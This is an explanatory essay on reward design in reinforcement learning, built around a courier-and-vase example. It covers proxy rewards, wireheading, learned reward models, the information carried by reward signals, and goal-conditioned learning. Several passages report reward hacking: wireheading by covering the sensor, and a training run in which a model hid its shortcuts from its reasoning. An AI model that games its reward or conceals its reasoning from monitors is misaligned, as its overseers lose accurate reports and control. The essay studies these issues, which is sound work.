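A reward function can have any number of inputs. The average brightness of a photograph is a single number that depends on every pixel. The owner could give +1 for a delivery, −5 for a broken vase and −0.1 for each noise complaint, and still send the courier one number. Sending more numbers would not help by itself. If she sent two separate rewards, one for arriving and one for speed, the courier would still drive through the vase because neither reward depends on it.

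As with the parcel and its scale, she needs another input, in this case a camera in room 3 and a program that can tell a broken vase from an intact one. The hard part is computing the number, and it would be just as hard if the result were a list.

An outside observer can provide the reward, so its inputs don't have to come from the courier's own sensors either. Bowling and colleagues show that their theorem also holds when the designer ranks histories of her own observations. She also applies the discount, so the agent only has to add up the rewards it receives.

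An agent can't fully adapt to a variable it doesn't observe, though. Suppose the vase is in room 3 on half of all days, and a courier that hurries past it breaks it one time in five, for a penalty of 10. Hurrying every day then reduces reward by an average of 1 per trip. Passing slowly is safe but reduces reward by 0.5 because it takes longer. A courier that can't see the vase therefore learns to pass slowly every day, while one that can see it slows down only when the vase is there, which reduces the average loss to 0.25 per trip.

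In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) observe that designers typically fix both the reward and the state representation, which determines what the agent can distinguish, in advance. They contrast this with people, who need to notice different things depending on their goal, such as the pedestrian signal when crossing a road or the type of approaching vehicle when hailing a taxi. In their framework, the goal determines which experiences count as the same state. For example, all routes to a park are equivalent to someone who only wants to get there, but someone who also wants coffee has to distinguish the routes that pass a café.

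### Why designers leave things out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws on economics to argue that even a careful designer will fail to list everything that matters, and that misspecified rewards are a fundamental problem rather than a result of poor engineering. Contracts between people have gaps too, because drafting takes effort, people make mistakes and some terms are hard to enforce. A human courier's contract wouldn't mention a vase in the way, but the courier would walk round it because people generally consider breaking other people's things wrong. The paper concludes that AI systems will need technical means of taking such harm into account.

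Naming the vase is not enough if the designer measures it badly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of faulty reward, which the courier can illustrate:

- Misweighting: the reward includes both deliveries and the vase, but the penalty for breaking the vase is too small.
- Incorrect ontology: the reward uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as the absence of a crashing sound instead of an intact vase.
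- Incorrect scope: the camera covers only the left half of room 3.

The paper constructs nine such rewards in four simulated environments, trains agents on them, and scores the agents by the true reward, which is the one the designers wanted. In its traffic example, the true reward combines commuting time with acceleration, which affects carbon emissions. A misweighted reward gets the relative importance of commuting time and acceleration wrong.

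### Omitted attributes and shared resources

Leaving something out of the reward could be harmless, because the omission alone gives the agent no reason to damage it. The courier breaks the vase only because going round it takes time. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of this competition for resources.

In their model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and a constraint limits which combinations are feasible, so that beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot then changes the world gradually, staying within the constraint, until the proxy is as high as it can get. They assume nothing else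 about how the robot reaches that point.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers may add up to at most 100, which represents the users' limited attention. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers give the system only revenue and quality. Suppose these start at 3 each, with diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, and no attribute can fall below 0:

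| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy increases with each row of the table, while true utility increases at first and then falls below its starting value. Someone who checked the system early would have concluded that the proxy was good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that this eventual loss of utility occurs for every pair of attributes the designers might have chosen.

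They prove that if the process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be the best one for the proxy.

How bad this is depends on how low the minimum is. In a smaller example from Neth, people value happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A robot that maximises happiness alone drives beauty to its minimum, because even a tiny gain in happiness raises its score. If that minimum is 0, happiness and the total are both 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness rises only to 4.32 and the total is −5.68. If beauty can fall to −100, the total is about −95.7.

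Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify the condition behind such unlimited losses. For any level of utility, the states that satisfy the constraint and are at least that good must form a compact set. Here, this means that raising or lowering any attribute far enough makes the state either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. They prove that this condition holds if and only if every incomplete proxy can push true utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

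The condition typically holds when an attribute becomes less valuable or harder to increase as there is more of it. It fails if trading one attribute for another always remains worthwhile. For example, suppose the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Every unit of x the robot gives up for a unit of y makes the person better off by 1, so maximising the proxy also maximises true utility.

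### How much the theorem proves

The theorem does not show that an incomplete proxy makes things worse in any particular case, because an attribute's actual minimum may be high. In Neth's example, a world starts with 2 of happiness and 2 of beauty, and maximising happiness raises the total from 4 to 4.25. Compactness also rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can still do harm when there is such a limit.

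Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. A world that starts with 3 of happiness and 3 of beauty meets the condition because its total of 6 is higher than any total possible without beauty, but a world that starts with 2 of each does not. When the condition holds, a robot that settles at the best state for its proxy leaves the person worse off than before, though the result doesn't establish how soon this happens.

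If the vase is cheap, enough faster deliveries can make up for the courier breaking it, but no number of them can if the owner would rather have no courier than a broken vase. If the vase is on a shelf out of the way, breaking it wouldn't make deliveries faster. So leaving something out of the reward causes harm only if the agent can gain by sacrificing it and the loss outweighs the gain.

### Proposed remedies

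One remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is a robot that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. However, the robot may achieve little. In the recommendation example, holding diversity and well-being at 6.4 leaves no room to improve revenue and quality. Such a robot is also hard to program, since it has to avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed for it.

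The person can instead replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. These options guarantee nothing if the robot might destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, since the only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. The paper therefore assumes an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only as far as it needs to in order to raise the proxy. The person includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity, those that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. Small enough changes then always help, so the robot has to move slowly enough for the person to react.

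In the recommendation example, the designers' proxy is right at first because revenue and quality have the highest sensitivity. Once all four attributes reach 5, the designers should stop. From other starting points, the guarantee can stop applying before the best state is reached. If three attributes are at 4 and the fourth is at 7.2, the three are equally sensitive, so no two stand out as the most sensitive, although the total is 19.2 and 20 is possible. Combining the two remedies solves this. The person includes the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds everything else fixed. Repeating this procedure leads to the best possible state.

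Neth objects that these procedures require information the designers lack, which is why they needed a proxy in the first place. To find the most sensitive attributes, they have to measure community well-being and know how much it matters. If they could do that, they could have included it in the proxy from the start. He suggests the more modest rule of stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling. The rule doesn't guarantee the best state, or even an improvement, since the first step may already do damage.

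### A variable and its sensor reading

Suppose the owner now installs the camera in room 3 and subtracts 10 whenever the picture shows a broken vase. The reward depends on the picture, which usually matches the vase's actual condition but can differ from it. A courier that tapes a photograph of an intact vase over the lens can drive through the real one without a penalty. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments that electrically stimulated the pleasure centres of animals' brains.

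*Learning What to Value* (2011), by Daniel Dewey, argues that reinforcement learning can define only agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau examine the consequences using an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the environment and the agent. Their agents are idealised learners with unlimited computing power, and they can program the box to change their observations before they receive them.

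Rewards in this model run from 0 to 1, and an agent with a delusion box can permanently set its reward to 1. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), which assumes the agent earns the maximum reward if there is no box. So the agent will use the box whenever p exceeds 1/(2 − r), and may use it at lower values of p. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.

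Replacing the reward with an explicit goal does not solve the problem if the agent judges success by its observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent programs the box to show it the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal, if that is quicker than achieving the goal. An agent that tries to predict its observations uses the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment avoids relying on the box, because observations it invents teach it nothing about that environment.

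These results describe what an ideal maximiser would do with such a device, and a particular trained agent may behave differently. But they show that measuring another variable doesn't make the reward depend on the variable itself. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, note a similar distinction in philosophy, where a desire can count as satisfied either when the desired thing happens or when the person believes it has happened. The owner wants the vase to be intact, but the camera can only provide evidence that it is.

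They have in mind future systems with a utility function over states of affairs instead of a reward signal. Such an agent would use its observations to infer the state of the world, and then evaluate that state. For example, a courier that knows it has taped a photograph over the lens also knows that the vase behind the photograph may be broken. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* describes this design as the natural way to avoid wireheading, though it requires an accurate model of the environment. The post adds that agents with inaccurate models will have much simpler problems anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

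Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning*, propose an agent that treats the reward signal as evidence about an underlying utility function and maximises that utility instead of the signal. A courier designed this way would take a penalty of 10 as evidence that broken vases are bad. Covering the lens would give it less evidence about what the owner wants, but wouldn't make a broken vase any better.

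### When the agent's concepts change

If an agent evaluates its own model of the world and then improves the model, its utility function may not cover the new states. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in 2011. Suppose the courier's model has two states for the vase, intact and broken, and its utility function assigns −10 to the broken state. With better vision, the courier learns to distinguish vases that are chipped, cracked or glued back together, but its utility function assigns no value to these states.

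The designer could translate the old rule by asking how the old model would have classified each new state. But the old model may have classified a vase with a hairline crack as intact because it couldn't detect the crack. The translation would preserve that mistake, which the owner might well not want. A reward computed by the owner's equipment avoids this problem, because the equipment keeps applying its old rule however much the courier learns, though the photograph over the lens could still make that reward inaccurate.

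In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues call the problem representation drift. In an example from earlier work, a designer builds an agent to make as many diamonds as possible and defines diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Even this simple definition may fail when the agent learns about quarks and deeper layers of physics. Nobody has a comparable definition of happiness. Herd and colleagues worry that an agent could start by making people happy in ordinary ways and later, as its understanding grows, decide that forcing heroin on them serves the goal better.

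### Things people value that no sensor reports

Suppose the owner's grandmother gave her the vase. If the courier breaks it and replaces it with an identical one, no camera in room 3 will show a difference, but the owner has lost what she cared about. She values the vase's history, which is part of her understanding of the world and which a sensor can't detect by examining the object. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, uses the term "pointers problem" for the difficulty of connecting such human concepts to something in a machine's model.

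Rewarding a measurable substitute for what people want can go badly wrong. Muehlhauser and Helm consider a very powerful machine whose designers define pleasure, using the best available neuroscience, as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. The machine could restructure people's brains so that lying motionless on the ground gets the maximum gloss. The gloss is real and measurable, but few people would say it was what they had in mind.

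People may not know exactly what they have in mind, either. Muehlhauser and Helm quote Marvin Minsky's 1984 warning that "our goals themselves are ambiguous", so making it easier to tell a machine what we want would not be enough. The owner may never have considered whether a repaired vase would still be her grandmother's, and until she does, she has no answer to program into the courier.

### Innate drives and learned rewards

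A few built-in variables don't seem to limit what an animal can care about. Herd and colleagues describe a system in the mammalian brain that registers whether basic needs have been met, such as getting food when hungry, and reinforces the actions that led there. Nothing in it refers to money, mushrooms or stamp collections, but people come to want all three. In their account, whatever reliably predicts a reward becomes rewarding itself.

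The value the courier learns for room 4 is a weaker form of this because it depends entirely on the original reward. If the owner removes the +1 in room 5, the entry for moving right from room 4 falls to 0.5 after one more run and to 0.25 after another. A learned reward in Herd and colleagues' sense can persist after its original source is gone. Their example is a Christian who helps the poor for religious reasons, loses his faith, and still considers helping the poor worthwhile.

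Learning new rewards lets an agent pursue goals beyond its predefined variables. It also helps when concepts change, because a person's values do not all depend on one definition. But it makes goals unpredictable, so the agent's owner has less control over what it will care about. Herd and colleagues point out that people redecorate their homes and collect stamps while their neighbours go hungry, and a designer wouldn't want a machine's goals to wander like that. Fixing the goals in advance prevents this but leaves the machine vulnerable to representation drift.

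In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) complained more broadly that existing machine learning systems could handle only a few inputs and outputs, usually on a single predefined task in an unchanging environment. They described a progression from such systems to ones that could learn many unfamiliar tasks in many unfamiliar settings, and noted that even tidying a playroom, which five-year-olds do routinely, was beyond the systems of the time.

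The part about inputs is out of date. Amir and colleagues list later successes of reinforcement learning, including superhuman play in video games, complex manipulation by robots, and language models that learned mathematical reasoning. An agent that plays a video game from the screen image has thousands of inputs. The part about a preset task has held up better, since someone usually still decides before training what will earn a reward.

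Nivel and colleagues propose an alternative that still has preset goals. Their system starts with a small "seed" of code and top-level goals from its designers, then generates its own lower-level goals and learns new skills as it works. They built a prototype that learned to take part in spoken dialogue by watching people. Although they designed the system to be independent, they don't let it rewrite the part that manages its motivations, because it might then override its designers' constraints.

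### Rewards learned from human judgement

The main reply to the predefined-variables argument is that designers no longer have to write the list. They can show people pairs of short recordings of the agent's behaviour and ask which is better, then train a neural network, called a reward model, to give the preferred recording a higher score. The agent learns from those scores. A common version assumes that a person prefers recording A to recording B with probability

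P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

The probability is 0.5 when A and B have equal scores and about 0.88 when A scores 2 points more. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

If people consistently prefer the recordings in which the vase stays intact, the network can learn to give a lower score when there are pieces on the floor, without anyone having to define "broken vase". This greatly weakens the claim that designers can use only variables they have named, because people can recognise many things they couldn't define and can convey them to the agent through their judgements.

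The variables still have to appear in the recordings, and the comparisons have to show how much each one matters. Suppose the score is a × delivery + b × vase, where each term is 1 if things went well and 0 if not. If the vase survives in both recordings of every pair, b adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out of the difference. The data then fit b = 0 as well as b = 100. During training, the courier may still find that driving through the vase is faster, and the model's score for doing so will depend on b, which the human comparisons did not constrain.

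Similar gaps appear if the vase falls over behind the camera, or if people pay attention only to the parcel. If the vase breaks only in recordings where the parcel is also late, the model cannot learn whether people disliked the broken vase or the late parcel. A learned reward replaces a list of variables with a set of recordings and judgements, which can be much richer but is still incomplete.

Neth sees the same rise and fall of true utility in experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023), where true performance eventually declined as agents got better at maximising a learned reward model's score. He also doubts that learning people's preferences is easier than building a proxy, because under the usual axioms the preferences and the utility function contain the same information.

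*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how a reward model with access to every relevant variable could still confuse reward with value, and so reward a means as if it were an end. The paper proves that even slight confusion can cause severe misalignment. In its main example, reaching the final goal earns a large reward, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn that reward again. The faulty reward function gives an intermediate goal only a twentieth as much reward, but a policy that stays there gets a higher average reward.

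Suppose the courier earns 100 points for a delivery, and fetching and delivering the next parcel takes 200 minutes, so delivering earns 0.5 points per minute. People who compare recordings might prefer one in which the courier has reached the door of room 5 with the parcel, because a delivery is about to follow. If the reward model turns this preference into 5 points for each minute at the door, the courier earns the most by standing there all day. Another sensor would not help, because the model's inputs already include the courier's position and the parcel's state. The result shows how much damage the confusion can do, but not how often it occurs in learned reward models, a question the paper also raises.

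Designers sometimes train several reward models and require the agent to do well on all of them. This can expose errors on which the models differ, but as Neth notes, all the proxies can still miss a feature that nobody can measure. If the vase was intact in every recording, training more models on those recordings gives no further information about what it is worth.

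## How much a good-or-bad signal tells the learner

Suppose the courier's owner has finally put everything she cares about into the reward. She inspects the building each evening and gives the courier 1 if the day went well and 0 if it didn't. The courier has made several hundred moves since the morning, but it receives only one number for all of them.

### Bits per result

Information theory measures such a signal in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A predictable answer carries less. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the result gives it on average

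H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. With a 1% chance of success, a success carries 6.64 bits because it is so surprising, while a failure carries only 0.0145. Successes are rare, so the average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits.

The essay *bits per sample* compares a good-or-bad signal with supervised learning. If the learner assigned the correct answer a probability of p, seeing that answer provides −log₂ p bits of information.

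| Chance of success | Bits from pass or fail | Bits from the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 16.6 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 |

The first row roughly describes an untrained language model guessing the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of 100,000.

On average, the correct answer carries at least as much information as the reward, because a learner who sees the correct answer can also tell whether its own was right. The essay concludes that reward is more informative once the chance of success exceeds 50%, as the last row suggests, but the two columns in that row measure different things. The 0.15 bits is the surprise when the learner's favourite answer is right, while the 0.47 bits is an average that includes the more surprising cases in which it is wrong.

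A pass-or-fail result carries at most 1 bit, but other scalar rewards can carry more. A reward with 1,000 equally likely values would carry about 10 bits. An agent that receives a reward after every move can also learn more per episode than one that receives only a pass-or-fail result at the end.

### One number for every action

Language models usually learn from reward by a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly instead of keeping a table of values. The model writes an answer of T tokens, and a checking program gives the whole answer a reward R. As *ARCA* (2026) sets out, the standard update is

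change in θ = α × (R − b) × [∇ log π(y₁) + ∇ log π(y₂) + … + ∇ log π(y_T)]

θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, α is the learning rate, and π(y₁) is the probability the model gave to the first token. The symbol ∇ marks the direction in which changing θ raises that probability fastest. The baseline b is typically the average reward for the same prompt. The factor R − b is the same for every token, so the update pushes the probabilities of all the answer's tokens up if its reward is above the baseline and down if it is below.

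The courier can use this method too. Suppose it keeps one number θ for each room, all starting at 0, and moves right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), initially 0.5. While θ is 0, a move to the right contributes +0.5 to the sum for its room, and a move to the left contributes −0.5. On its first run, the courier starts in room 3 and moves right, left, right and right, which takes it to room 5 for a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1 and no baseline, θ for room 3 rises to 1, so the courier will now go right from there 73% of the time. θ for room 4 stays at 0 because the courier turned back from there once and finished the task from there once, and the update gave both moves equal credit.

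This is the credit assignment problem in a single update, and repetition solves it. Suppose a language model includes a certain step in half its answers, and succeeds 60% of the time with the step and 40% without it. With a baseline of 0.5, each answer that contains the step gets +0.5 or −0.5, averaging +0.1. A step that makes no difference averages 0. After 100 answers with the useful step, the average is still uncertain by about 0.05, so the model needs many answers to tell a helpful step from an irrelevant one.

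Subtracting the baseline, a constant, from every reward reduces this noise without changing the average update. The average stays the same because, at any point in an answer, the contributions of all possible actions, weighted by their probabilities, add up to zero, like the courier's +0.5 and −0.5.

### When every answer fails

A popular way to choose the baseline is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the method compares them with one another. In the version that *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) uses, the score of answer i, which takes the place of R − b, is

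Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

With eight answers and rewards of 1 or 0, the scores are:

| Correct answers | Score of each correct answer | Score of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

If all eight answers fail, every reward equals the average and every score is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so programs usually add a tiny constant to it.) The model learns nothing, even if one answer contained a single slip and the other seven were nonsense. If the model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, all eight answers fail in 92% of groups. With 32 answers per question, the figure is still 72%. At a 50% chance of success, fewer than 1% of groups of eight have identical rewards.

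So how much the learner gets from each signal depends heavily on the difficulty of the tasks. *Bits per sample* points out that trainers can raise the difficulty as the model improves, or let a game-playing agent compete against an opponent almost as good as itself, which keeps its chance of winning near 50%.

### Estimates and a measurement

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that a training run on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each delivers 320,000 bits of information, if each answer yields one bit. At that rate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million answers, would have received about two thirds of a megabyte. Because each answer contains thousands of tokens, this is about a thousand times less information per token than in supervised learning. For comparison, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL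 for Frontier Models* puts the capacity of GPT-4, an earlier language model, at about 3 bits per token of its training text.

One bit per answer is the maximum, reached only if the model has a 50% chance of success on every question. If reinforcement learning provides so little information, a small set of new weights should be able to store all of it, which the company could test. LoRA, the method in the title, freezes a model's existing weights and trains only a small set of new ones, called an adapter. On a model with 8 billion parameters, the smallest adapter had 3 million, and training it worked as well on mathematics problems as training the full model.

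Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured stored information directly. They trained identical adapters on a small language model using the same 2,000 three-digit additions, either by supervised training on the correct answers or with GRPO. Both methods raised accuracy from 77% to about 94%. To measure what each adapter had stored about its particular examples, they compared the number of bits it saved in encoding the training answers with the number it saved in encoding answers to unseen additions. After correcting for chance differences between the two sets, they found that supervised training had stored about 193 bits and GRPO about 57. These figures exclude what the adapters learned about addition in general, so the extra information stored by supervised training was of little use for this task.

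In a second task, Tan and colleagues trained the model to answer questions such as "What is the code of user80400?", whose answers were secrets it could not work out. With supervised training, the model stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% of the information in eight-digit codes. With GRPO, it stored none. During GRPO training, the model made 1,536 guesses at each two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the data, and at most 10 were right. It never guessed an eight-digit code correctly.

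The one-bit limit applied to the secrets, where the reward could only rule out wrong guesses one at a time. In the additions, the model usually produced the right answer by itself, and a reward then reinforced the whole answer. The experiment covers one small model and two artificial tasks, but the same reasoning applies to any fact that an agent is unlikely to guess.

### Penalties without reasons

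A reward also doesn't identify what caused it. If the courier hurries through the crowded hall at noon and gets −1, the cause could be the speed, the route or the time of day. A policy-gradient update makes all three less likely, along with everything else the courier did on that run.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google meant to penalize a language model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Taking a shortcut means passing the check on a task without doing the task properly. The model could avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and the number was the same either way. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

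According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% during the run, so the model was not taking fewer of them. In a comparable run without visible reasoning to penalise, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts. The penalised run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Google cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

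The same ambiguity affects rewards for success. *bits per sample* suggests that a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model reasoned carefully or matched the problem to a familiar type, and that matching spreads because the model does it more often. It suggests this may be why models that excel in coding competitions still leave obvious bugs in larger programs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so researchers can test such explanations.

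### Scores for steps and feedback in words

One remedy is to score each step, which works best where each step can be checked on its own. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a model has to write a path through a network of linked points. An outcome reward gives it 1 only if the whole path is valid. A process reward instead checks at each move whether the next point is linked to the current one and whether it is the target, so a model that goes wrong on the ninth move still gets credit for the first eight.

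Mathematical reasoning is harder to check this way, because a strange-looking step may turn out to be the key to the proof. *RAPID* (2025), which trains small language models on mathematics and coding, uses only a final reward for this reason. It cites DeepSeek's finding that step-level rewards may not help, since it is hard to predict whether an unfinished answer is on the right track. In such tasks, a reliable final score can be more useful than many unreliable scores for individual steps.

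Step-level scores do much better when a good judge is available. In another 2025 experiment, Thinking Machines Lab replaced the final reward with a score for every token, based on how closely the model's choices matched a teacher model's. The lab reported that training was 50 to 100 times faster. Each score is still a single number, so the gain came from giving more of them. But the method requires a teacher that can already do the task.

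Feedback in words can give the reason as well as the verdict. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) compares three responses to the same faulty program. A failed test shows that something is wrong, an error message may show where, and a colleague can explain why the approach is mistaken and what to do instead. Turning all three into one number before the learner sees them discards most of this information.

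An explanation is more useful the more possible causes it rules out. Suppose one of eight equally likely faults makes the courier collide on every run. A note that identifies the fault carries 3 bits of information. Without the note, the courier could find the fault in three runs by correcting half of the remaining possible faults on each run and checking whether it still collides. A policy-gradient learner would need many more runs because it varies its behaviour at random instead of planning such tests.

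Verbal feedback also has limits. The learner must already understand the words, and a colleague's explanation can be wrong in a way that a failed test is not. *Experience Is More Than Reward* accepts that measured results can correct mistaken human beliefs, and would keep reward as one signal among several.

### Reward as a message

*Some Insights into Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Li, 2020) proposes putting more information into the reward itself. It treats reward as a message in a language that the designer and the learning algorithm have to agree on. An ordinary scalar reward is then a message in a language whose only words are numbers.

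His argument starts with an agent whose goal is to maximise its total reward over a finite life. The agent learns the total only at the end, when it can no longer use it. Q-learning corrects its table after every move instead of waiting for the total, but the best action may depend on how much time is left. The table therefore needs a separate entry for each moment, and because the agent reaches each moment only once, a correction can help only a successor that inherits the table. Li therefore thinks an agent can learn within one lifetime only if its goals recur and its reward indicates which goal is current.

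In his prototype, the reward has two parts. The reward state identifies the current local goal, such as getting food. The reward value is a score the agent receives when it achieves the goal or runs out of time. The agent keeps a separate pool of policies for each local goal. When pursuing a goal, it reuses a policy from that goal's pool, alters one slightly or creates a new one, and it keeps the policies with the best scores.

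Li tested this in an 11-by-11 grid, where an agent fetches food and carries it home through one of two tunnels. It has 24 steps for each trip and runs for 100 million steps. Four actions in 74 open cells allow 4⁷⁴ policies for each goal, few of which work, so Li added partial scores for distance travelled. The agent then learned to reach the food every time after about 25 million steps, or about 8 million if it also favoured taking the same action in similar positions. In another version, the partial scores led it towards the longer tunnel. With the same preference, it learned to reach the food reliably after 50 million steps and had switched to the shorter tunnel by 90 million.

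The experiment shows that the design works, but Li did not compare it with an agent that receives only a scalar reward. His argument also depends on giving every moment its own entry. The courier in the corridor returns to the same five rooms on every run, and its table does not record the time, so what it learns on one run helps it on the next. Even if the time were recorded, a neural network would apply some of what it learns at one moment to similar moments. Li acknowledges this but regards it as a side effect.

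The first part of Li's message is close to a goal description. A designer could send "get food" to the agent as an observation and keep the score as an ordinary scalar reward. The agent would receive the same information, so Li's argument mainly supports telling the agent its current goal, through whichever channel.

### Why a few bits can be enough

Despite these limits, reinforcement learning often improves language models quickly. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that a model can go from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and sometimes improves a lot in ten. Each update in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 512 answers, so at one bit per answer, ten updates would provide at most 5,120 bits, the size of a 640-character plain text file.

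The post, which is labeled speculative, attributes this to how relevant the information is to the task. Predicting the next word of a text provides a lot of information, but most of it has little to do with any particular task, while a pass-or-fail result concerns only success at the task. According to the post, reinforcement learning also beats repeated supervised training on the model's own successful answers, even though that training provides a signal for every token.

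Relevance can't fully explain that second result. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, the policy-gradient update is the same as the update for supervised training on the successful answers, because the failures are multiplied by 0. Any advantage over supervised training must come from the rest of the method, such as a baseline that pushes the model away from failures, or sampling new answers after every update.

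A more convincing part of the explanation is that the model already knows most of what it needs. A few thousand bits can be enough to select among abilities it learned from text, but not to teach it a language. This fits the measurements of Tan and colleagues, in which reward improved the model's addition but taught it none of the secrets. It also explains why developers often train a model on examples of a task before rewarding it, so that some of its first attempts succeed.

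Prior knowledge is not necessary, though. AlphaZero learned Go from wins and losses alone, starting from random play. It always faced an opponent of its own strength, which kept the results informative, and it could play as many games as its computers allowed. A courier that can break things in a real building has far fewer attempts to learn from.

An agent can also learn from what it observes. When the courier tries to move left from room 1 and stays where it is, it gets a reward of 0 but can still learn that there is a wall. *bits per sample* makes the same point about an entrepreneur whose company fails. Most of her experience comes from what she observed along the way, and very little from the one bit of the outcome. The estimates of bits per episode are therefore limits on what an agent can learn from its reward, and an agent that also learns to predict its surroundings can learn much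 more from the same episode.

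## Goals given as target states or measurements

A courier that sets out for room 5 and ends up in room 2 gets a reward of 0, but it has found a way to reach room 2. It can't record this in its table, because every entry estimates the return for reaching room 5. To use this experience, the agent needs a value function that also takes the goal as an input. Q(s, a) then becomes Q(s, a, g), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then pursues goal g as well as possible.

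### A table for every room

Each goal has its own reward function, which still returns a single number. If the courier's goal g is a room number, the courier gets a reward of 1 for entering room g and 0 for every other move, and the run ends when it arrives. After each move, the courier updates its table as in ordinary Q-learning, using the reward and the entries for goal g.

With five possible goals, four starting rooms for each and two moves, the table has 40 entries instead of eight. Once the courier has learned them, the entries for room 3 are:

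| Goal | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Room 2 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Room 4 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Room 5 | 0.729 | 0.9 |

If the owner wants a parcel in room 2 tomorrow, she enters 2, and the courier uses the row for room 2 without new training.

The courier can also learn about several goals from a single move. After one straight run from room 1 to room 5, the original table had one entry above 0. The larger table has four, because the courier entered rooms 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each arrival achieved one of the goals. Q-learning allows this because it is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one way of acting from experience gathered while acting in another.

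Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993) presented DG-learning, an early algorithm of this kind for goals that change over time. The algorithm transferred knowledge well between goals and outperformed Q-learning in a fairly large artificial environment with an element of chance. *Dynamical Distance Learning* (2019) describes her function as representing the shortest path between any two states. The courier's entries can also be read as path lengths, since 1 means one move to the goal, 0.9 means two and 0.81 means three.

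### From many learners to one network

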